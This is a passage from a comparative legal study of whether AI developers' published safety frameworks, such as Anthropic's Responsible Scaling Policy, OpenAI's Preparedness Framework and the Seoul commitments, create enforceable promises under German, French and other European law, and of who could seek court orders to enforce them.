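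He argues that an agreement isn't needed to keep people from making gifts without thinking or receiving gifts they don't want. Formal requirements can deal with the first problem and a right to refuse with the second. Italian law gives debtors such a right. Under article 1236, a creditor's declaration releasing the debtor ends the debt unless the debtor objects within a reasonable time.

The usual objections to dropping acceptance seem weak for transactions like these. Hogg mentions a debtor who does not want to be released because he thinks it dishonest not to pay in full, but a right to refuse protects that debtor too. The Société de législation comparée suggests that the dispute is probably more theoretical than practical. That is a fair comment on rewards, where a court can nearly always treat some act as acceptance, but it is less convincing for the sample pledge, where requiring acceptance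 would by itself defeat the claim.

Defenders of the German rule make a more serious objection: without acceptance, judges can use only intention to tell promises from plans. Scottish judges have had a general rule enforcing unaccepted promises for centuries, and have responded to this problem by reading promises strictly. If another country adopted Hogg's approach, its courts might do the same, and most public statements by companies would remain unenforceable.

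MacQueen, unlike Hogg, thinks that what the recipient does after the statement may help a court decide whether it was a binding promise. If he is right, a hospital group that rebuilt its systems around a developer's models because of the pledge would have better evidence than a reader who did nothing, even though neither needs to accept the pledge.

### The systems compared

The table covers a case in which the developer has published the sample pledge on its website without a disclaimer and the claimant has no contract with the developer.

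| System | General rule or list | Form required | Likely result for the sample pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scotland | General rule | Signed writing, except in the course of business | Possibly binding, but courts read promises strictly |
| Nordic countries | General rule | Usually none; special rules for gifts | Possibly binding if it is a promise and has a definite creditor |
| Belgium | General rule, in article 5.125 | Usually none, but the promisor must declare it | Best prospects, if the claimant proves legal intention and is an addressee |
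| Italy | List, in articles 1987 and 1989 | Publication | Not binding as written; could bind if it named a group |
| Austria | List, in § 860 | Publication | Not binding |
| Switzerland | List, in article 8 | Publication | Not binding |
| Netherlands | Contract required; reward treated as an offer | None for an ordinary offer | Not binding |
| Spain | Contract required, except for rewards | Publication | Probably not binding |
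| PECL and DCFR (not law) | General rule | None; DCFR requires notice or publication | Binding if a reasonable reader would see a legal commitment |

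## Do developers' safety frameworks show an intention to be bound?

Even where courts can enforce a promise that nobody accepted, they do so only if its maker intended a legal obligation, not just a moral one. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI states in its safety framework that it means to be legally bound. A court would therefore have to infer the intention from the framework's wording and the circumstances in which the developer published it.

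### How a court finds the intention

In Germany, § 133 BGB requires judges to look for the real intention behind a declaration rather than cling to its literal wording, and § 157 BGB requires them to interpret contracts according to good faith and common usage. Judges read the two together and ask how a reasonable person in the addressee's position would have understood the words. For a page on a public website, that person is an ordinary member of the company's intended audience.

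In 1984 the Federal Court of Justice applied this test to a savings bank that had told a supplier in writing that it had guaranteed a customer's debts. The bank thought it was only reporting a guarantee it had given earlier, but no such guarantee existed. The court treated the letter itself as the guarantee, because the supplier could fairly read it that way and the bank could have realised this with proper care. A court could treat a developer's safety framework the same way, even if the developer claims it was only describing its internal procedures. The developer's position is better than the bank's, though, because the bank had written to one creditor about a definite debt.

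A 1974 decision supports the developer's position more strongly. Five people played the lottery together, and the one responsible for the slip failed to hand in the agreed numbers, which then won. The Federal Court of Justice held that he had not taken on a legal duty, because no reasonable member of the group would have risked financial ruin for a favour. A developer could similarly argue that no sensible reader would think it had accepted unlimited liability to the whole world by publishing a policy. This is a good argument against damages for a catastrophe, but a weaker one against an order not to release a model, because the developer would then face only a delay, though possibly a very expensive one.

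French judges look for an unequivocal intention to be bound. In the prize-letter cases they inferred it from firm and precise documents, and they found it in Camaieu's promise despite the label "exclusively moral". An ambiguous pledge is probably less likely to bind a developer in France than in Germany, where the developer can be bound by what a reasonable reader understood.

Several features of a safety pledge would count in the claimant's favour under any of these tests. "We will not" is firmer than "we aim to". A defined threshold suggests that the developer has thought about when it must act. The developer also invites strangers to believe the pledge by publishing it. If it hopes to win customers that way, it is harder to treat the pledge as a private record of its plans.

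The word "voluntary" counts against the claimant, but less than it may seem. People in AI policy generally contrast "voluntary commitments" with binding rules, and § 157 refers judges to common usage. A reader who knows this usage would probably take the word as a sign that the company is not accepting legal liability. Strictly, though, the word means only that no law forced the company to make the promise. Every contract is voluntary in that sense, and so is Ben's promise to support his sick sister.

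### Anthropic's current policy

Anthropic chooses its verbs with some care in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. It "will" publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and it "will" keep its protections against chemical and biological misuse at least as robust as they are now. It "expects" to meet its own recommendations to the industry on chemical and biological weapons but does not guarantee that it will. It "aspires" to advance its most ambitious recommendations but writes that it cannot commit to following them unilaterally. It describes the targets in its safety roadmap as public goals, not "hard commitments".

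A claimant could argue that a company which says some of its statements are not hard commitments invites readers to treat the rest as hard commitments. Anthropic made a similar distinction in October 2024, when it called its descriptions of planned safeguards "non-binding". The inference is reasonable, but it does not quite establish an intention to be legally bound, because Anthropic was distinguishing commitments from goals, and even a hard commitment can be moral rather than legal.

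The policy's firmest promises concern procedure, and neither would stop a release. The company undertakes not to impose non-disparagement agreements that would discourage staff from raising safety concerns in public, and to protect employees who report breaches of the policy from retaliation. Both promises are precise and have an obvious audience, so a court could find an intention to be bound in them more easily than in the rest of the document.

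The promises about delay are in an appendix on competitors, and the two most important concern models that Anthropic calls "highly capable". A model qualifies if it crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research. This happens if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress reaches about twice its earlier pace for reasons that plausibly include automation.

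In the first scenario, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong safety argument. It will delay as needed until it matches or exceeds their precautions. In the third, a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, and Anthropic is obliged only to make a significant effort to do so.

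The word "will" is as firm here as in the sample pledge, but the triggers are very different. A claimant would have to prove what Anthropic knew about its rivals, and the company warns that it will often lack this information and must use its best judgment. The appendix also contains no promise to delay in what seems the most likely situation, where several companies are close together and at least one has weak safeguards. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but a reasonable reader would not take that as a promise to pause.

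### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the Seoul commitments

OpenAI comes closer to the sample pledge. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) states that "We won't deploy these very capable models until we've built safeguards" that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. It defines two levels of capability, High and Critical, for biology and chemistry, for cybersecurity and for AI self-improvement. For example, a model reaches the High level in biology if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating a known biological threat than the tools available in 2021. Models at the High level need safeguards before deployment. If a model reaches the Critical level, the framework instructs OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

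OpenAI also says it publishes its rules and reports on them so that the public, governments and other companies can trust that it follows the framework. This is useful evidence for a claimant, because a company that asks people to rely on its word cannot easily say that it expected nobody to take the promise seriously.

Other parts of the text weaken the promise. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, but OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, can act without the group and may accept whatever risk remains. The instruction to halt appears under the heading "guidelines". If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own, but only if it announces the change, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and remains more protective than that developer. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on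 this version, concludes that it "isn't much of a commitment", because the sections on safeguards do not specify how much assurance the safeguards must provide.

The promise still has some content even though OpenAI's leadership has the final say. If the leaders released a High model without considering its safeguards, they would breach the promise even on its weakest reading. If they considered the safeguards and wrongly judged them sufficient, the claimant would have to show that OpenAI had promised adequate safeguards and not just a decision about them.

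OpenAI has since published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its duties under Californian and EU law. When OpenAI (2026) announced it in May, it called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, which includes practices that go beyond the law. A developer could argue that one document covers its legal obligations and the other its own policy. But a company can bind itself to do more than legislation requires, and that is usually why it makes a promise.

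Google DeepMind is more cautious about acting alone. The 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework provide that a model that reaches a critical capability level will be deployed only after an internal body has found the safety case adequate. But the company presents some of the measures as recommendations to the whole industry, and warns that whether it adopts them may depend on whether others do. With that warning, the framework hardly shows an unequivocal will to be bound.

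The Seoul commitments of 2024 contain the broadest promise to halt, covering both development and deployment. Their signatories include the French developer Mistral AI and the large American companies. The companies described the commitments as voluntary, and each sets its own risk thresholds. The governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced the text at a diplomatic summit, which suggests a political undertaking to governments more than a private-law promise to anyone else.

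The companies' reservation that their "approaches" may evolve covers only how they will achieve the agreed outcomes. They did not reserve a right to abandon those outcomes, and they promised to explain any changes in public. A claimant could therefore argue that a company that rewrites its own framework remains subject to its Seoul promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) says that it helps to satisfy those commitments. The argument is a sound reading of the text, but it only helps a claimant who first shows that the Seoul promise was legally binding.

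| Text | Strongest promise | Softeners | Disclaimer of legal effect | Revision clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (replaced) | Pause training until the required security is in place | Interim measures; may lower safeguards if a rival lacks them | None | Board approves; publication before the change takes effect |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Delay development and deployment in two scenarios | "Voluntary"; depends on competitors and on Anthropic's judgment | None | Board approves; publication by the date of effect |
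| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | No deployment of High models without sufficient safeguards; halt at Critical until it has specified safeguards | Leadership may accept remaining risk; may adjust to rivals | None | "Living document"; yearly review; no promise of advance notice |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | No deployment while remaining risk is unacceptable | OpenAI decides what is acceptable | None | Publication of material changes within 30 days after the update |
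| Seoul commitments | No development or deployment if risks exceed thresholds | "Voluntary"; companies set the thresholds | None apart from "voluntary" | Approaches may evolve, with public reasons |

None of these texts contains a clause like Umicore's, which denies outsiders any rights. The omission helps a claimant a little, because a large company's lawyers know how to write a disclaimer. But the company may also have left one out because it never imagined that anyone would sue on the document.

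On the wording alone, a German court could find an intention to be bound in OpenAI's promise about deployment, but it probably would not, given the discretion of OpenAI's leaders and the policy setting. A French court would have more difficulty because it would look for an unequivocal will. Anthropic's earlier policy would have given a claimant stronger evidence than its present one.

### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

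Anthropic described version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force from May 2025, as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The policy grouped those safeguards into AI Safety Levels and required a particular level for each capability threshold. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed it.

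Anthropic also set out what would happen if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready. The company could first use interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking certain answers. If these were not enough, it would withdraw the model and replace it with a less capable one, or delete the model's weights if the problem was security. Meanwhile, it would not train any model that was equally or more capable. If a model in training reached that level, Anthropic would "pause training" until it had put the security standard in place and established that the standard was sufficient. The company expected to need the harsher steps only rarely, but it did not make them optional.

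Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and replaced this system. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies' actions from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the demanding safeguards for future models are now recommendations to the industry. The company replaced the general promise to pause with the promises about competitors described above, and added the safety roadmap and regular risk reports. A small revision in April clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause even when the policy does not require it.

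Anthropic's main reason was that one company's pause might not make the world safer. The February version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful developer can no longer do safety research at the frontier. In its announcement, Anthropic added that it had found thresholds much harder to apply than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies took so much time that more powerful models were available before the studies ended.

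Anthropic also thought it could not meet some of the higher standards alone. It cited a RAND report that described protection against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community. The company could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but decided that this would defeat their purpose.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change by arguing that revision had always been possible. Critics replied that the company had broken its promises. Both sides can cite version 2.2 of the policy. Under that version, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy could propose changes, and the board could approve them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in Anthropic's governance. The clause set no limit on what they could change. In a footnote to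 the clause, Anthropic warned that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures.

The footnote supports Karnofsky, because readers could see from it in 2025 that competition might lead to weaker safeguards. But it also gives the critics their best textual argument, because Anthropic named the circumstances in which it might lower the safeguards, and readers could infer that it would not lower them in others. In February 2026 the company wrote that the situation in which a careful developer pauses while others press ahead had "not yet arisen", and that it wanted to prepare for it. Anthropic therefore seems to have relied on its general power to change the policy, not on the exception in the footnote.

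Karnofsky's position is legally stronger, because a court would read the promise together with its revision clause. Anyone who read the whole document could see that the board might change it, and the board did so openly. The critics have a better case about the impression Anthropic gave. The phrase "public commitment" appeared in the first sentence of the summary, while the revision clause came near the end, so people who read only the beginning could reasonably have expected more permanence.

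The timing also favours Anthropic. Two weeks before the new version took effect, Anthropic had determined that Claude Opus 4.6, its newest model, did not cross the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, though it admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out. Even if the model had crossed that threshold, version 2.2 would have required ASL-3 security and a written case that Anthropic had dealt with the risks of misaligned models. The company had already activated ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. A claimant would therefore struggle to show that a duty to pause had already arisen when Anthropic removed it.

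### Can a promise survive a revision clause?

If a court found an intention to be bound, the developer's next defence would be that it had reserved the right to change its mind.

Under article 1304-2 of the French Civil Code, an obligation is void if it depends on a condition that depends solely on the debtor's will. If Ben promises Anna €500 "if I feel like it", he owes her nothing. The rule voids the whole obligation, not just the condition, so it would not help a claimant who wants to remove a revision clause and keep the pledge. The developer is more likely to invoke it, arguing that a pledge which lasts only as long as the developer wishes is no obligation at all.

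The claimant can answer that a right to end a promise is different from a right to decide whether it ever binds. A tenant who may give notice at any time still owes this month's rent. French law also makes open-ended obligations terminable, since article 1210 of the Civil Code forbids perpetual undertakings and article 1211 lets either party end an open-ended contract on reasonable notice. On this view, which seems the better one, "we will update this policy" lets the developer change or withdraw the pledge, but the pledge binds it until it does.

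The developer also partly controls the trigger of the sample pledge, because no model will cross T unless somebody trains one. That does not make the pledge void, since the developer does not control what a trained model turns out to be able to do. Wording that leaves the result to the developer's own assessment is riskier. Anthropic's promise to delay "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" depends on what the company believes, not just on what it wants, and a court could ask whether it honestly held that belief and had evidence for it. German law goes further where a contract lets one party determine what it must do. Under § 315 BGB, that party must in case of doubt decide fairly, and a court can replace an unfair decision.

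The nearest German rule on withdrawing a public promise is § 658 BGB, which governs the revocation of a promise of reward. It requires the revocation to be announced, so if it applied by analogy, a developer could not rely on a new policy it had not announced. Anthropic's practice fits this rule because the company undertakes to publish a new version by the date that version takes effect. OpenAI allows itself up to 30 days after a material update of its Frontier Governance Framework to publish the changes, so readers could meanwhile be relying on a text that the company no longer follows.

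A customer whose contract includes the pledge is better protected. Under § 308 no. 4 BGB, a business cannot use its standard terms to reserve a right to change what it has promised a consumer, unless the change is reasonable for the consumer. German courts also consider this rule in contracts between businesses. A clause that let the developer drop safeguard S at will would probably be invalid, but one that let it replace S with an equally effective safeguard would probably be valid.

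### A pledge revised before or after the trigger

Suppose that a developer publishes the sample pledge on 1 March and adds that the policy is a living document. On 10 June its tests show that a new model crosses T. The safeguards S will not be ready until October, but the developer releases the model on 1 July. Suppose also that a court treats the pledge as binding and that the claimant is entitled to rely on it.

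If the developer withdrew the pledge on 20 May, it would be safe under the German rule on rewards, because it would have announced the withdrawal on the same website before anything had happened, and § 658 does not require notice. Leyens's idea of a revocable commitment leads to the same result.

French law could lead to a different result. If a court applied article 1211 and considered three months reasonable notice, the pledge would remain in force until 20 August. The model crossed T during that period, so the release on 1 July would be a breach. Belgian law also requires reasonable notice to end an open-ended contract. The developer would reply that it had already told everyone, in its revision clause, that the policy could change at any time, and a court might therefore accept a much shorter notice period, or none.

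Now suppose that the developer withdrew the pledge only on 20 June, ten days after the tests, when the condition had already been fulfilled. In French law, article 1304-6 makes a conditional obligation unconditional once its condition is fulfilled, and a debtor cannot normally cancel an existing debt just by announcing it. The German rule on rewards has a similar cut-off, since Anna cannot revoke her notice after Ben has found the cat. But that rule protects Ben because he has done what she asked, and nobody has done anything for the developer. A German claimant would do better to rely on the general principle that one party cannot cancel an obligation alone.

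A court that had accepted the pledge as binding should treat the withdrawal of 20 June as effective for later models but not for this one. The developer could still argue that a duty to pay €50 is complete once it arises, whereas a duty not to release a model continues from day to day, so ending the policy might end the duty for the future. But in the sample pledge the developer promised to hold the model back "until safeguards S are in place", so the developer itself set when the duty would end. If it could end the duty earlier, as soon as the model crossed T, the pledge would protect nobody in the only case for which the developer made it.

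A developer can also get around the pledge without withdrawing it, by changing the definition of T. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May 2026. In July it revised its threshold for automated research, explaining that it would not count as crossed if AI progress was much faster than it would be without AI tools but was not speeding up overall. The company gave reasons for both changes, and definitions need correction as people learn how to measure these abilities. But raising T on 20 June would have the same effect on the model in the example as deleting the pledge, so a court should apply the same cut-off.

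The date of the trigger may be uncertain. Suppose early results on 15 May suggested the model would cross T, and the developer postponed the decisive test until it had changed its policy on 20 May. § 162 BGB treats a condition as fulfilled if the party it would disadvantage prevents it in bad faith, and article 1304-3 of the French code contains a similar rule. A claimant who could prove why the developer delayed the test might therefore move the trigger back to May. The reason would be hard to prove because the company holds the results and the emails about them.

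### OpenAI's Astra and the moving trigger

This problem arose in practice on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had Critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI explained that a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, and it paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements.

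On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the Critical threshold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework at the same time. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested protections.

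In its 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the text before any of its models reached the Critical level. Readers could tell from this that the rules for such models were unfinished, and could infer that the revision would come first. In August, however, the revision overlapped with a model reaching that level.

If the 2025 text were a binding promise, a claimant would point out that OpenAI undertook to "halt further development" but delayed only parts of it. OpenAI could reply that the duty to halt lasted only until it had specified Critical safeguards, and that it did not determine that Astra was Critical until September. The claimant would answer that the framework also requires additional safeguards for models "forecasted to reach" that level, so the duty began in August. But the instruction to halt does not mention forecasts, so OpenAI has the stronger argument here.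 The case would then depend on when OpenAI specified the new safeguards.

OpenAI's conduct in those weeks is some evidence that it takes the framework seriously, since it slowed down a valuable model when it could have changed the text first. It is weaker evidence of an intention to be legally bound, because a company that regarded its promise as purely moral, or worried about its reputation, would have acted the same way.

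## Who could claim performance, and what could a court order?

Even if a court accepts the sample pledge as binding and the developer is about to break it, someone still has to bring the claim and ask for an order that the court has power to make.

### Why an obligation needs a creditor

Under section 241(1) BGB, as translated in the University of Konstanz's *Excerpt of the German Civil Code* (2021), a creditor is entitled to claim performance from the debtor, and that performance may consist in forbearance. A promise to withhold a model can therefore create an obligation, just as a promise to deliver one can. But the sample pledge does not name a creditor.

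There are practical reasons for requiring an identifiable creditor. If Ben owes Anna €50, she can sue him, give him more time, settle for €40 or forgive the debt, and a judgment between them ends the matter. If a developer owed its pledge to the whole world, nobody could do any of this on everyone else's behalf, so a developer that needed another week would have no one to ask. Even if it won against one claimant, it could face the same claim from another, because a civil judgment generally binds only the parties.

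Courts also expect claimants to have a stake of their own. German civil courts reject claims by people who only want to see the law observed. Article 31 of the French Code of Civil Procedure requires a legitimate interest in the outcome, and some statutes allow only particular people to bring a claim. Judges tend to leave interests that everybody shares equally, such as avoiding a catastrophe, to public authorities.

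The debtor need not know from the start who the creditor is. French law allows two parties to make a contract for the benefit of a third, and under article 1205 of the Civil Code that beneficiary need only be identifiable when performance is due. By analogy, a court could enforce a promise to "every hospital that uses our models", because the developer could list those hospitals on the day of the release. If the promise were made to the world, the court would have to narrow the class of creditors itself, probably by asking whom the developer was trying to persuade.

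### Who might come forward

The hospital group has the strongest claim to performance because it signed a contract with the developer in reliance on the pledge. Its claim fails if the contract excludes the pledge, or if the pledge concerns a model the group will never use. A consumer with a monthly subscription is in a similar position and has more statutory protection, but has too little at stake to justify a lawsuit.

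An engineer at a French subsidiary could invoke the case law on employers' undertakings only if the pledge gave the staff some advantage or guarantee. Employees are in a stronger position where a statute gives their representatives a right, such as the right to be consulted. On 15 July 2025 a judge in Créteil suspended a press group's use of generative AI tools until it had finished consulting its works council, according to CMS's *Intelligence artificielle*. The journalists' union SNJ reported a penalty of €1,000 for each day the group failed to comply. But CMS's *Copilot 365 n’est pas un projet important rendant nécessaire la consultation* describes a Paris decision of February 2026 that found no duty to consult over Microsoft's assistant. French judges are evidently willing to suspend the use of AI tools at short notice, but these cases concerned tools that the employees themselves would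 use.

A rival developer may have held back its own model because it believed the pledge. It could estimate the revenue it lost. The Cour de cassation did enforce Camaieu's promise to its competitor Nelson, but Camaieu had made that promise to Nelson by name. The rival would also have to explain why it relied on a policy that the other company could revise. If the two companies had instead promised each other to delay their releases, a competition authority might ask whether they had restricted competition.

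A person whom the model has injured has an obvious interest in the pledge, but it is usually too late for her to demand performance. She would seek compensation instead, which depends mainly on whether the developer was careless. German courts sometimes extend the protection of a contract to outsiders who are close to it, such as the hospital group's patients. These outsiders can claim damages for harm they have suffered, but they cannot make the developer keep its pledge before harm occurs.

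Public bodies act under statutory powers, so they rarely need to be creditors. Under article 93 of the EU AI Act (European Commission, *Article 93*), the Commission may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. If a provider uses a "structured dialogue" with the AI Office to offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission may make them binding. A pledge that the developer has only put on its website does not qualify. This procedure is quite close to the Roman promise to a city, because a public authority receives the promise and can act on it.

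An association usually has no contract with the developer and has suffered no loss. It can sue only if a statute allows it to act for other people.

### How a pledge becomes part of a customer's contract

The hospital group can avoid the creditor problem by relying on its own contract. Beckers, Leyens and several French writers accept that a company's public statements can shape a later contract. The group would want to show that the pledge was online when the group signed, that the group cared about the pledge, and that the developer knew this. A tender document with questions about safeguards would be good evidence, as would a sales presentation in which the developer repeated the pledge.

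Consumers get help from Directive (EU) 2019/770, which governs digital content and digital services. A service must have the qualities that a consumer can reasonably expect, taking into account the trader's public statements, particularly in advertising. The trader can escape by showing that

- it did not know of the statement and could not reasonably have known of it,
- it had corrected the statement by the time of the contract, or
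- the statement could not have influenced the consumer's decision.

The directive also covers many consumers who provide personal data instead of paying. A chatbot user could therefore argue that a service running on a model beyond T without S lacks a quality that the developer led him to expect. The argument works only if the pledge describes the service he receives. If the developer sells the dangerous model only to banks, his chatbot is no worse. Even if he wins, he can have the service corrected, pay a lower price or end the contract, which would not protect anybody else.

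Developers can use their terms of service to exclude the pledge from the contract. Software contracts commonly include an entire-agreement clause, which provides that the written terms replace all earlier statements. Such a clause has considerable force between businesses. But § 305b BGB gives individually negotiated terms priority over standard terms, so the clause would not cancel an assurance that a sales manager gave the hospital group during negotiations. A pledge published for everyone is not an individually negotiated term, so the group would be wise to have the developer repeat it in an email.

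These clauses are weaker against consumers. The EU directive on unfair terms lists terms that limit a trader's duty to honour its agents' commitments as potentially unfair. Under the digital content directive, a trader can exclude a quality that consumers would normally expect, but only if it specifically informs the consumer and the consumer expressly and separately agrees, so a line in the terms of service is not enough. Developers may instead leave the promise intact and limit the remedy, for example by capping damages at a year's fees.

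### Collective claims

Since June 2023, the Representative Actions Directive (*Directive (EU) 2020/1828*, 2020) has required EU countries to let "qualified entities" sue on behalf of consumers. Member states designate these entities, which can be consumer organisations or public bodies. To sue in another member state, an organisation must be non-profit and independent, and must have been publicly active in protecting consumers for at least twelve months.

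A qualified entity can seek an order to stop or prohibit a practice, or redress such as compensation or a price reduction. To have a practice stopped or prohibited, it need not prove that anyone has suffered a loss or that the trader acted intentionally or negligently. The directive allows the court to order a defendant to disclose evidence once the entity has presented the evidence reasonably available to it. Disclosure would be valuable against a developer, because the developer's own test results show whether the model has crossed T.

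The main obstacle is that the directive covers only infringements of the EU laws listed in its Annex I that harm, or may harm, consumers' collective interests. National law governs whether a promise binds its maker, and no act on the list requires companies to keep their promises in general. A broken pledge alone therefore falls outside the directive, and the entity has to show that the developer also infringed a listed act, such as the directives on unfair commercial practices, unfair terms or digital content. *Article 110* of the AI Act (European Commission) adds that Act to the list. The hospital group cannot benefit in any case, since the directive protects only natural persons acting outside their trade or profession.

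Member states may go further, and France has done so. Journal officiel's *LOI n° 2025-391 du 30 avril 2025* (2025) allows a group action over any breach of a business's "legal or contractual" obligations that affects several people or companies in a similar situation. Earlier French law confined such actions to a few sectors, such as consumer protection and the environment, according to Ministère de la Justice's *Circulaire du 1 août 2025* (2025). Approved associations can sue. Non-profit associations that have been registered and active for two years can sue only to stop a breach, and only if their statutes cover the interests at stake. The public prosecutor can also sue to stop a breach. Qualified entities from other EU countries can seek an order to stop a breach only if it infringes a law listed in Annex I.

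A French association that campaigns for AI safety could therefore sue on behalf of hospitals and private subscribers together if the pledge had become part of their contracts. For a bare pledge, it would have to argue that a unilateral undertaking creates a "legal or contractual" obligation. This is plausible because article 1100-1 of the Civil Code extends the rules on contracts to unilateral acts. The association would still need to identify a group of people to whom the developer owed the undertaking, since the group action statute lets it sue but does not create the obligation.

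German law is also wider than the directive in one respect. The collective actions statute, as reproduced in Haufe's *§§ 1*, covers claims and legal relationships of many consumers against a business, without reference to Annex I. It also counts firms with fewer than ten staff and at most €2 million in annual turnover or assets as consumers. An association could use a model declaratory action under this statute to establish, for many customers at once, that the pledge is part of their contracts. To get an injunction, it generally has to use a different statute and show an invalid standard term or a breach of consumer protection law.

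### What the court can order

Civil-law courts treat performance as the normal remedy for breach of contract, whereas English judges usually award damages. Read literally, the old article 1142 of the French Civil Code gave the creditor only damages for a broken promise to do or not do something. According to *Les techniques de préservation de l'exécution en nature* (2022), lawyers now accept that a creditor can enforce a promise not to do something, not just claim damages for its breach.

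Article 1221 of the reformed code makes this explicit. In the translation by French Business Law, a creditor may demand performance after formal notice unless

- performance is impossible, or
- there is "a manifest disproportion" between its cost to a debtor in good faith and its benefit to the creditor.

The Cour de cassation once held that a buyer could insist on having a house rebuilt because it was 33 centimetres too low. More recently it has been less strict. When neighbours wanted two blocks of flats demolished for exceeding the size allowed on their estate, the court upheld a refusal to order demolition and left them with €20,000 and €50,000 in damages. Critics thought this devalued contractual rights. German law has a similar limit in § 275(2) BGB, which lets a debtor refuse to perform if the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the creditor's interest.

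The creditor can demand only what the debtor promised. In December 2024 the Cour de cassation ruled on a demand for bottled water by customers of a water company in Mayotte whose taps were dry. It held that enforcement in kind extends only to the obligation agreed. A claimant relying on the sample pledge could therefore demand that the developer wait for S, but could not ask the court to design other safeguards.

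German courts enforce orders to refrain with fines or detention. According to WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, § 890 of the German Code of Civil Procedure allows a fine of up to €250,000 for each culpable violation, or detention of up to six months, with total detention limited to two years. The fines go to the state. *Fining abroad is fine* (Kluwer Patent Blog, 2011) reports that the EU Court of Justice approved the enforcement of such fines in other member states, so a defendant cannot avoid them simply by keeping its assets elsewhere in the EU.

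French judges use the *astreinte*, a penalty that grows for as long as the debtor disobeys. It has no general statutory ceiling, so a judge can set it high enough to matter to a very large company. The creditor normally receives the money, but in a group action it goes to a fund that finances such actions.

### A week before the release

The developer in the earlier example plans to release a model beyond T on 1 July, although S will not be ready until October. On 24 June the hospital group, whose contract includes the pledge, asks a court to intervene. A full trial would take far too long, so the group needs an interim order.

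In Germany the group would apply for a preliminary injunction under §§ 935 and 940 of the Code of Civil Procedure. *Preliminary injunction proceedings* (2013) notes that a claimant can file with the court that would hear the main case. The group must show that its claim and the urgency are probable, but it need not fully prove them. German courts frequently grant these injunctions when the claimant wants to stop the defendant from doing something, according to Willkie's *Introduction to German Civil Procedure* (2023). They need not wait for the first breach if the facts show that it is imminent, as a published release date would.

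The greatest deterrent to seeking an interim order is probably § 945 of the same code. If the order turns out to have been unjustified from the start, the claimant must compensate the defendant for the resulting loss, even if the claimant was not at fault. A hospital group that obtained an order delaying a frontier model by three months and then lost at trial could owe more than it is worth.

In France, an urgent-applications judge can order the performance of an obligation that is not seriously disputable. An obligation based on a safety pledge would be very easy to dispute, at least until a higher court has ruled on one. The same judge can also act to prevent imminent harm or stop a manifestly unlawful disturbance, even if the obligation is seriously disputed. The group would need evidence that releasing the model without S was likely to cause harm soon, not just that the developer was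 about to break its word. The group-action statute gives a pre-trial judge similar powers to stop an alleged breach, though its wording fits a breach that has already begun better than one planned for next week.

A recent Dutch case shows that a court can act quickly against an AI developer. In February 2026 Offlimits, an expertise centre on online abuse, sued X and xAI, whose chatbot Grok let users undress people in photographs (Golunova, 2026, *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*). The companies said they had installed filters, but Offlimits produced screenshots showing that the filters failed. On 26 March the court banned the undressing of people living in the Netherlands without their explicit consent. It also prohibited X from offering Grok on its platform while users could still use it this way. The penalty was €100,000 a day, up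 to €10 million. Offlimits (2026) argued that the order in effect applied worldwide, because Grok did not check where the people in the pictures lived.

The Amsterdam court relied on data protection and criminal law, not on a promise. Offlimits could also test a product already on the market, but the hospital group has no access to the model before release and may know of the test results only from a leak. Article 145 of the French Code of Civil Procedure allows a judge to secure evidence before trial where there is a legitimate reason, which could help if the group had a few more weeks.

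If the evidence were good enough, a French or German judge could order the developer not to release the model. The order would have to describe the prohibited conduct carefully. WIPO explains that a German injunction covers only the actions described in its operative part, although the court's reasons may show that it extends to a variation. If the order named only one version of the model, the parties could dispute whether it covered a slightly modified version with a new name.

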